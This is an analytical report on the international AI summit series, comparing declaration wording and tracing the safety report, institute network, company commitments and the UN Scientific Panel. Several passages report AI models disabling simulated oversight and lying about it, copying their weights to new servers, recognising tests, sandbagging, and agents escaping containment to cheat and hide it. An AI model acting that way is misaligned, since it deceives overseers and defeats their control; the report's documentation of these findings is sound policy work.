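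### Has frontier risk been added?

By early December 2026 the Swiss government had not made frontier risk a priority for the summit, although some members of parliament were pressing it to do so. The wording of the second priority could cover frontier risk. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official page of the federal communications office (BAKOM), describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments in the field.

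Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, has mostly spoken about other topics. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, he spoke for about 40 countries and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That week he also called for international AI regulation to be as lean as possible, as *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports.

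In September, several heads of technology companies called for a slowdown so that people could better understand the threats from AI. Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke in Bern only days later, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026), but still put Switzerland's appeal to AI companies first and international cooperation second. Netzwoche's report on the same speech, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), gives the main aim as showing that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects.

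Members of parliament then began to press for a different agenda. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* on 2 October that members from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. A motion by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues would require the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially powerful AI.

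The government opposes that motion, though it partly shares the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, is one of the politicians behind a separate motion backed by all the parliamentary groups. He says the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept it, and has begun to speak more ambitiously about the summit. In *Parldigi direkt*, a column for a Swiss technology site, Andrey (2026) calls for an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and for independent laboratories to test models.

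Andrey is an advocate, so the claim that the government has become more ambitious needs support from its actions. Accepting a motion that asks for ambition and money commits the government to much less than starting treaty negotiations would. Still, by late November, discussing frontier risk in Geneva had more open political support than it did in August, when the government chose its priorities.

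The groups that the organisers hear from want different changes. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a consultation where participants wanted human rights at the centre and asked for harms such as biometric surveillance to be a priority alongside frontier risks. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) records requests for events in several regions, more participants from the Global South and openness about who sets the agenda. Gianotti could meet many of these requests without narrowing the summit, but ministers have limited time to negotiate at a two-day meeting.

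The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit. If the informal troika still operates, the Emirates and India will both help prepare the Geneva summit.

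## What do the four summit declarations show when compared line by line?

The main texts of the four AI summits total about 3,500 words, so anyone can check a claim about their wording in an afternoon. After the New Delhi summit, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, reported that the summit's declaration did not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas governments at Bletchley had repeated both.

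### Counting the words

The four texts are the Bletchley Declaration on the UK Government's website, the leaders' Seoul Declaration as the Australian Government reproduces it, the Paris statement on the site of the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The counting rules are:

- Headings inside a text count. Titles, annexes and the lists of signatories at the end do not.
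- Plurals and hyphenated forms count, so "risk-based" is a use of "risk" and "pro-innovation" a use of "innovation".
- "Cybersecurity", "safeguards" and "innovative" do not count.
- "Inclusivity" counts together with "inclusive" and "inclusion", because it was one of the three goals in Seoul.
- Names count, for example "AI Safety Summit".

Each cell gives the rate per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets.

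| Text | Words | Safe, safety | Risk | Catastrophic | Frontier | Secure, security | Inclusive, inclusion | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 13.2 (15) | 15.9 (18) | 0.9 (1) | 7.0 (8) | 0.9 (1) | 5.3 (6) | 1.8 (2) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 17.6 (12) | 5.9 (4) | 0 | 2.9 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 7.3 (5) | 4.4 (3) |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 7.5 (6) | 1.3 (1) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 (2) | 5.0 (4) | 3.8 (3) |
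| New Delhi, 2026 | 916 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 (4) | 0 | 4.4 (4) |

The clearest trend is the declining use of the word "risk", with most of the drop between Bletchley and Seoul. The only risk mentioned in the Paris statement is the one AI poses to "information integrity", mainly through disinformation.

"Safe" and "safety" appeared more often per 1,000 words in Seoul than at Bletchley, even though Seoul is where governments first gave other goals equal prominence. This is partly because four of the 12 uses in Seoul are in titles such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, compared with one of the 15 at Bletchley. Without names, the rates are nearly the same, at 11.7 and 12.3. Three of Seoul's other eight uses are in the formula "safety, innovation and inclusivity". So leaders in Seoul still wrote about safety as a goal but much less about the dangers that make it necessary. In Paris they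 named no danger in any of their six uses of the words, two of which are in a sentence praising the earlier summits.

The New Delhi declaration never uses the word "inclusive", although the summit's purpose was to widen access to AI. It refers to "access" and "all countries" instead. It also leaves out human rights, privacy, bias and disinformation, all of which are in the Bletchley Declaration. It barely mentions harm of any kind, and the closest it comes is a reference to AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. The text therefore doesn't show a shift from future harms to present ones.

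The smaller numbers are weak evidence, because in texts this short one extra word changes the rate by about one per 1,000. The rise in "innovation" from Bletchley to New Delhi is only two more uses, one of them in a heading. "Catastrophic" appears only once across the four texts, and the only "security" in the Bletchley declaration is food security. But the falls in "risk" and "frontier" are too large to be accidents of phrasing.

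### Is CEPA right?

CEPA's claim is correct. The New Delhi declaration contains neither word, and it doesn't contain "safe" or "harm" either.

CEPA quotes the text less accurately, reporting that governments agreed that "potential security aspects remain important". In the official version, governments agreed that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects "remains important", so they were endorsing further study. The phrase resembles one from Bletchley, where governments called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them". The Indian drafters may or may not have worked from that sentence, but their text refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks", uses "important" instead of "urgent", and doesn't mention actions.

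The words "risk" and "safety" were already absent from the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, nine days before governments adopted the final text. The draft is almost identical to the final version, but it is marked "revised" on its cover page, so an earlier version may have been different.

Two headings in the Indian summit's declaration replace a word from the name of the matching working group, which suggests a deliberate choice more strongly than a single change would. According to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, the groups were called "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The declaration's headings are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

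Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, offers a more innocent explanation for the bland wording, arguing that getting 89 parties to agree made the text broad and generic. India's foreign ministry now lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The size of the group probably explains much of the vagueness, but it doesn't explain the missing "safe", because the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title by consensus in 2024. The word is also acceptable in New Delhi. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the concept, points out that GPAI's ministers met there in December 2023 and made "safe" the first adjective in their description of good AI.

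### What governments recognised and what they promised

Diplomats choose verbs carefully. A government that "takes note" of something, for example, has not agreed to anything. So a second comparison sorts the declarations' main statements by verb, and it depends less on vocabulary than the first.

| Text | Only recognised, noted or praised | Promised or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | The relevance of shared principles and codes of conduct; the importance of a pro-innovation approach | To cooperate on AI's risks in general; to intensify cooperation on frontier risks; to support a research network on frontier safety; to continue that research and a global dialogue |
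| Seoul | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; the companies' safety commitments | To support AI safety institutes; to "strive" for cooperation on safety research; to include more stakeholders |
| Paris | The Bletchley and Seoul summits; the voluntary commitments made there | To start a UN dialogue and scientific panel; to keep addressing risks to information integrity; to continue work on transparency |
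| New Delhi | Every charter, platform, playbook and set of principles from the summit | To foster shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity; to advance "shared aspirations" |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments used the verb "resolve" four times, three of them about frontier AI. They resolved to identify and understand frontier risks but to act on them only "as appropriate", which left the most important of the three commitments optional.

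The Seoul leaders were more cautious. They supported safety institutes that already existed or were being set up, and did no more than "note" the companies' promises. They wrote a plain "we will" only once, about bringing more stakeholders into the conversation.

The verbs make Paris look weaker than it was, because governments there listed several things they had already done, such as launching the public-interest AI platform, which is worth more than promising to do them. On safety, though, they referred only to past work. They also weakened another passage in the last days before the summit. In the 7 February version, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance, but in the final text they only take note of discussions about it.

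The New Delhi declaration uses "take note" six times and "voluntary" ten times in 916 words, so a government could ignore every initiative in it without breaking a commitment.

Governments wrote about bridging the digital divide at Bletchley and again in Seoul. The Paris statement was the first to put access at the top of its list of priorities. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) incorrectly credits the Paris statement with recognising, unlike earlier declarations, that wider access to AI was needed to reduce digital divides.

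### A study of 13 documents

Researchers have run more elaborate analyses of AI policy texts, but mostly not of these declarations. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, none of them a summit declaration. Eight come from the EU, and one each from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe.

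A legal researcher read six of the documents and marked every concept that seemed important. This produced 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents. The team also ran BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings and lists each group's typical words, on each of the 13 documents. Because BERTopic does not name the groups, two team members with expertise in law and computer science labelled them independently and then agreed on common labels. This gave 100 topics for the EU documents and 58 for the rest, with 26 in both.

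The main concepts in the OECD's Recommendation were stakeholders, privacy, employment, human rights and risk. In the G20's 2019 statement they were sustainable development, innovation, the economy, diversity and inclusion, and stakeholders. Golpayegani and colleagues found that these two texts and the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the Secretary-General's advisory body, had many topics in common, while UNESCO and the Council of Europe paid more attention to vulnerable groups. The evidence on the UN is a little unclear because the paper's description of its method lists the UN report among the six documents the legal researcher read, but its summary of the results lists the Council of Europe's convention instead.

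The study supports a change over time only for the EU, where early documents were about ethical principles and later ones about risk categories, compliance and enforcement. The same team had reported this shift in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025). The EU's move towards risk is the opposite of the summits' direction. Some of it comes from the type of document, however, since the early texts are experts' guidelines and the later ones are a law and the official guidance on how to follow it.

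The study includes only one document each from the OECD, the G20 and the UN, so it can't show any change in those bodies. It lists the OECD's Recommendation under its original date of 2019 and doesn't compare it with the 2024 revision. Its ten themes also don't separate catastrophic risk from other harms. Testing the change at the summits would require several texts from each body and a category for frontier risk.

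### What counting misses

The results of the comparison depend more on which documents are included than on which words are counted. The Seoul Declaration mentions frontier AI twice, both times in the same paragraph about developers. The ministers' statement from the next day, which includes passages on weapons and loss of control, mentions it 13 times. More governments backed the ministers' statement than the leaders' declaration, so it could reasonably be treated as the main text. Counting only the leaders' declaration would date the loss of interest in frontier risk too early. The count also leaves out the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Ritchie and colleagues consider the most significant result of Seoul.

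Including companion documents can exaggerate changes between summits, because some hosts published more text than others. A count on Sunil Abraham's website, which covers several documents from some of the summits, lists "safe" or "safety" 82 times for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for New Delhi. The raw totals fall by 84% from Seoul to Paris, but the British and Koreans published more text. Per 1,000 words of the main declarations, the fall is 57%. Both measures show a decline, but its size depends almost entirely on which text is included. The site's count is also imperfect, since it shows no uses of "open" in the New Delhi text, where governments endorsed "open-source AI applications".

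Synonyms also make the declarations harder to compare. The Seoul ministers never wrote "catastrophic", but they used "severe" eight times for the same kinds of danger. The New Delhi text does not specify whether "security" covers the theft of a powerful model, its use in a biological attack or a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses. The same word can also mean different things in different texts. Golpayegani and colleagues found that international bodies agree on terms such as "trustworthy" AI but attach different values to them.

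None of the four declarations deals with military AI. The Paris organisers had a broad agenda, but a footnote in the circulated draft limits the statement to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

Officials can also continue work after they stop naming it. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a word count would pick up the loss of "safety" and the addition of "innovation". But Brookings reported in March 2026 that the renamed centre was still convening the international network of safety institutes.

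## What happened to the safety work that the first summits started?

The scientific report, the institute network and the company promises that came out of Bletchley and Seoul all continued after the summits moved on to other subjects. Researchers and officials did most of the work, and they had less and less contact with the leaders' meetings.

### A report that narrowed as the summits widened

Scientists have published three versions of the review that governments agreed to support at Bletchley. An interim version came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 for the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026 for the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired all three, and Britain's safety institute hosts the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

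The number of contributors grew from 75 for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) to 96 for the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and over 100 for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For the latest edition, more than 30 writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a full draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior academics, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the writers were assessing. The writers had the final say on the text.

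The January 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as misuse and loss of control. The 2026 edition dropped the first four subjects to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. Bengio explained that a careful review is most useful where uncertainty is highest, and that the UN Scientific Panel would cover the broader ground. The report therefore moved closer to Britain's original plan for Bletchley while the summits moved away from it, though it still has sections on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves.

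*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition of the report, objected that its section on reducing risk dealt mainly with technical methods. That description is fair, as the section was called "Technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 edition has a broader section that also covers how societies can absorb shocks from AI when safeguards fail.

### What changed between the editions

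| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current AI lacks the necessary capabilities; experts disagree about future systems | Same conclusion, with "modest" advances towards those capabilities | Same conclusion, but models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current AI poses this risk | A model sometimes beats experts with internet access at writing plans; one company raises its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers add safeguards because they cannot rule out helping novices |
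| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI handles tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations |

The findings on misuse changed most. In 2024 the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. By 2026 companies were adding safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that their models gave such help. This does not prove that a novice could now make a weapon, and it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, still hold people back. The companies' caution resembles an idea that some participants raised at Bletchley, that a model should be presumed dangerous until its developer shows otherwise.

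The conclusion about loss of control stayed the same, but the evidence behind it became less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what was presented to it as its own weights to new servers. Models still failed at other steps required for spreading on their own, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks, and they lost track of long tasks.

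Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes these failures harder to interpret and meant that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. The statement that current AI cannot cause a loss of control rests partly on such tests, so it deserved less confidence in 2026 than in 2024.

In October 2025 Bengio introduced shorter "Key Updates" because the field could change significantly within months or even weeks, as he explained in the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That update covered new capabilities and their consequences. The second, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025).

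Even this wasn't fast enough. The February 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, and its examples of AI undermining oversight came mostly from laboratories. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* reported more serious incidents, in which companies' AI agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. A minister who relied on the February edition that autumn would have had an outdated picture of the risk on which the summits were founded.

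### The United States leaves the panel

Thirty countries nominated experts to the panels for the 2024 and 2025 versions. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department both times. The other 29 countries, including China, were still on the panel in 2026, but the United States was not. Publicity for the 2026 edition referred to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

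Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international projects in general. Their refusal did little scientific harm, because researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT still wrote parts of the report and American companies still reviewed it. It mattered more politically, because most of the leading developers are American and their government no longer endorsed the shared account of what their products could do.

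Other governments found it easy to praise the report. Each version has a foreword by a minister from the country hosting the next summit. The foreword needs only the minister's approval and does not commit the government to anything. In January 2025 the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and Britain's Peter Kyle wrote that "safety brings trust!", a few weeks before France held a summit that gave safety little attention. A year later Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The declaration that India negotiated that month did not contain the words "safety" or "thresholds".

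Britain is the most likely sponsor of a third edition of the safety report, since it commissioned the earlier ones and supplies much of the staff. But it has no obligation to commission another, and it is unclear whether it will. The Oxford Martin School's 2026 assessment, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, criticises the series for its informal structure and ad hoc secretariat. The safety report has the same weakness, because one change of priorities in London could end it.

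The UN Scientific Panel's yearly report gives a cost-conscious government another excuse to stop funding the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. He also co-chairs the UN panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The best argument for keeping both reports is that Bengio's team narrowed the scope of its own in 2026. The UN panel also has to cover farming, culture and human rights, so it will have less space for the details of how a model evades a test.

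### New names for the institutes

The network of safety institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after governments announced it in Seoul. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to "advance AI safety", help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and propose ways to reduce harm.

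The network's members never all had the same job. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that their work variously included evaluating frontier models, drafting codes of practice and coordinating policy with other countries, and that each government decided what its institute was for. A member could therefore change direction without breaking any agreement with the others.

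Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego that December, the international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presented the network's new name as part of a trend.

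It was a trend in names, but there is much less evidence of a decline in the institutes themselves:

- **Members.** The same ten were on the list in November 2024, December 2025 and the summer of 2026. The United States, which had left the report's panel, stayed.
- **Money and staff.** The announcement of the network's new name, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentioned no change in either. Canada had given its institute C$50 million over five years, and France founded its own in January 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Those are founding decisions, though, and they don't show what each institute has spent since.
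- **Work.** The British institute kept testing for loss of control. Under its new name it published results on how well models could obtain computing power and do other things they would need to replicate themselves. It also continued to run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

The stated reason for the work changed more than the work did. The founders had written about understanding risks and reducing harm. In December 2025 the British government said that public trust was "vital to AI adoption" and would help bring jobs and innovation. "Measurement" also covers much more than safety, since the same methods can test how well a model writes software or handles customers' complaints. If officials later used the network mainly for such tests, that would be conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, but the change had not gone that far by late 2026.

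### What the network has produced

The institutes finished their first joint guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. They wrote it mainly for outside organisations that test AI. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable and keep proper records.

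It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester who asks a model one badly worded question about a virus and gets a useless answer may conclude that the model is harmless. A determined user would rephrase the question, break it into steps or give the model better tools. If one institute tries these methods and another doesn't, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

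Individual members wrote about related problems. Canada's institute argued that testers should publish their methods but withhold details that could help people build weapons or get round safeguards. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete product rather than the model inside it. France's institute advised testers with little time or money to start by asking what result would change someone's decision.

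That last piece of advice is hard to follow because it is often unclear who would make the decision. The guidance should make tests better and easier to compare, but the network has no power to delay a release. The institutes planned to work on AI agents next, a sensible choice given what Bengio would soon describe to the Security Council.

Meanwhile, the American government began to use test results in a way that the Bletchley participants had not managed to agree on. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first, so that the government could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), compares the request with an earlier directive that Anthropic restrict two of its models because of concerns about their cyber capabilities.

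Three years earlier, Clifford had conceded that companies could withdraw from the Bletchley testing agreement the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reject these demands. In this respect, government oversight of frontier models became much stronger after the summits stopped focusing on it. But only one government was exercising that oversight, for national security reasons, and countries such as Kenya and Australia would learn only the results that the US government chose to share.

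### How many companies kept their promise?

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and the total later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The deadline for the companies' safety frameworks was the Paris summit, and the British government was still updating its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

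The testing organisation METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from at least 11 companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They make up a little over half of the signatories and include the largest American developers.

It is less clear how many met the deadline. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to Kyodo News PR Wire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. If so, fewer than half of the companies that had one by that November had one when the year began. The rest either published in the six weeks before the summit or were late. Publication in those six weeks would be some evidence that the deadline worked.

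Publication was the easiest part of the promise. Companies also promised to stay within their own thresholds and be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the text, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found large differences in practice between companies. Mistral, a French signatory, had published a framework for screening what users type into its models, but nothing about testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta had published a proper framework, but then released its most advanced models for anyone to download without publishing an assessment of them against that framework, which did not require it to publish one. Meta could therefore follow its own rules and still be less open than it had promised in Seoul.

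Özcan and colleagues thought the underlying problem was that outsiders could not verify whether a company had applied its framework or whether the framework worked. They are from a think tank that favours stricter rules, but the International AI Safety Report supports them on this point. Its second update described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, even though companies were adopting them quickly.

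When the companies signed, Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The summits did not produce such measures, but by early 2026 a few jurisdictions had started to turn parts of the frameworks into legal requirements. Mistral had done little about its Seoul promise, but it reportedly agreed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which advises developers to take safety measures before they release a model. It may have agreed because the EU has a law behind the code.

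### The thresholds that governments never set

Ministers discussed common risk thresholds in Seoul, but governments did not adopt any of them in Paris or, a year later, in New Delhi. No government formally abandoned the plan, but it stopped appearing in summit texts.

Part of the explanation is scientific. In January 2025 Bengio listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the questions on which researchers most needed progress. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still described it as difficult to judge when a model is likely enough to escape control to justify mandatory safeguards. One difficulty is that a model may stay below separate thresholds for deception and hacking, yet be dangerous because it can do some of both. The OECD's consultation on thresholds had run into similar measurement problems.

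But uncertainty is a poor excuse for ministers who had promised only proposals. They could have agreed on provisional thresholds and revised them as the tests improved, as companies do with their own. The missing thresholds were the most serious loss from the first two summits, because setting them was the one task that technical bodies could not finish for the politicians. Some of the OECD's experts had already pointed out that how much risk a society will tolerate is a value judgment.

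### Who is no longer in the same room

The safety work mostly moved elsewhere rather than shrinking. The report and its updates became more frequent and more focused, the institutes produced common guidance, and more companies published frameworks. Only the work on government thresholds nearly ended.

The move weakened the safety work's political backing in two ways. First, it removed deadlines. Companies had to publish their frameworks by February 2025 because leaders were about to meet, which gave them a reason to finish. The New Delhi commitments set no new date for developers to show that they had applied those frameworks. The institutes released their guidance without an audience of leaders, at a gathering beside a machine-learning conference. The people best able to understand the guidance attended, but most of the people who could enforce it were absent.

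The second was the division between China and the United States. Until early 2025 both countries had nominees on the panel of the International AI Safety Report. Now only China does, while the United States belongs to the network of institutes, which does not include China. Contact with Chinese developers has also declined. Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition of the report, but no Chinese company is among the industry reviewers of the next one.

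## Did frontier risk gain ground at the United Nations?

American and Chinese experts still assess AI's risks together on the UN Scientific Panel, although the US government voted against appointing it. The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened shortly before the Bletchley summit. That body's brief went well beyond frontier AI.

### An advisory body that stopped short of an agency

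The body's 39 members published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024. The interim report listed seven jobs that needed to be done internationally. The first was regular scientific assessment, which governments could accept fairly easily, and the last was enforcing binding norms, which was harder for them to accept.

The United Nations' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was mostly about who takes part in governing AI. It counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI, but found none that was "truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage". It also compared seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and concluded that whole parts of the world had been left out. Someone with that complaint will want institutions that every country can join, whatever topics they discuss.

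The members also surveyed AI experts about risk. Less reliable public information and the concentration of wealth and power were among the most common worries. The members sorted risks by who or what was vulnerable, such as individuals, societies, economies and the environment. This works well for disinformation or job losses, but loss of control over AI is harder to place because everyone would be vulnerable to it.

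The report proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and a network of training centres and a global fund to help poorer countries. It did not propose an international AI agency. The members thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, and that it would then need powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Postponing the argument over an agency was reasonable in 2024, because they could not have won it, but they did not specify how serious the risks would have to become or who would decide.

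### What governments kept and what they dropped

Governments took up the two main proposals, a panel and a dialogue, within days. They committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. The Compact's stated purpose on AI was to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*).

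Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the two would work, which ended with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The resolution scaled back some of the advisory body's proposals. The body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but governments agreed to once. It had also wanted the panel to issue special reports when new risks emerged, but the resolution allows "thematic briefs" as the panel deems necessary and does not specifically mention new risks. The global fund was still a plan in July 2026, when Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for it soon.

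Countries disagreed most over how much influence governments should have on the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the bloc of developing countries wanted a channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Countries agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

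Commenting on the first draft in May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed two compromises: working groups that would report every six months, and an advisory council that could review the annual report. Governments adopted neither, so the panel reports faster than the bodies it was modelled on, but with less checking. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle, partly because so many people review its drafts.

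Governments also excluded military AI from both the panel and the dialogue, which limits the catastrophic risks the panel can assess. Its members interpret the exclusion as ruling out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. They can therefore assess whether a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it helps a state's weapons programme, even if the same model and pathogen are involved. The civilian mandate covers most ways of losing control of a company's AI agents, but only part of the misuse that worried governments at Bletchley.

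### Forty experts and a vote

Guterres chose 40 candidates from a search covering 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany, and eight from African countries. The resolution required expertise in AI or related fields. The members include computer scientists, the British researcher Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio.

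The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The American vote fits with what Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi later that month, when he rejected global governance of AI altogether. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on the panel because members represent only themselves. American opposition matters more for the panel's access to information, since most frontier developers are American and the panel cannot make them disclose anything. The US government could share its own test results, but it has little reason to after voting against the panel's existence.

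Under the resolution, the UN's AI panel assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and nothing requires it to give frontier risk more attention than topics such as farming. Euronews's headline calling it a "global AI safety panel" is therefore misleading. According to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), the panel is not a regulator and will not set rules or prescribe policy.

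### What the panel wrote about catastrophe

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its members first met. By then they had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. A full report is due in 2027.

The findings cover seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it may lead;
- its uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
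- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Catastrophic risk appears in the summary after several paragraphs on benefits and present harms. The panel warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It described two routes to such outcomes, both of which governments had discussed at Bletchley. People with little expertise might use AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology, and developers might be unable to control highly autonomous systems. The panel said that reliable methods "for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking".

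The panel makes its case for that sentence over several chapters. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people have fewer chances to notice a problem. Developers rely on tests to find out beforehand whether an agent is safe. But models can often recognise tests, as the International AI Safety Report had also found, and a model that also deceives its testers could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. The panel concluded that current oversight has no robust way to catch this. It added that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which may speed up AI progress and leave even less time to solve the problem.

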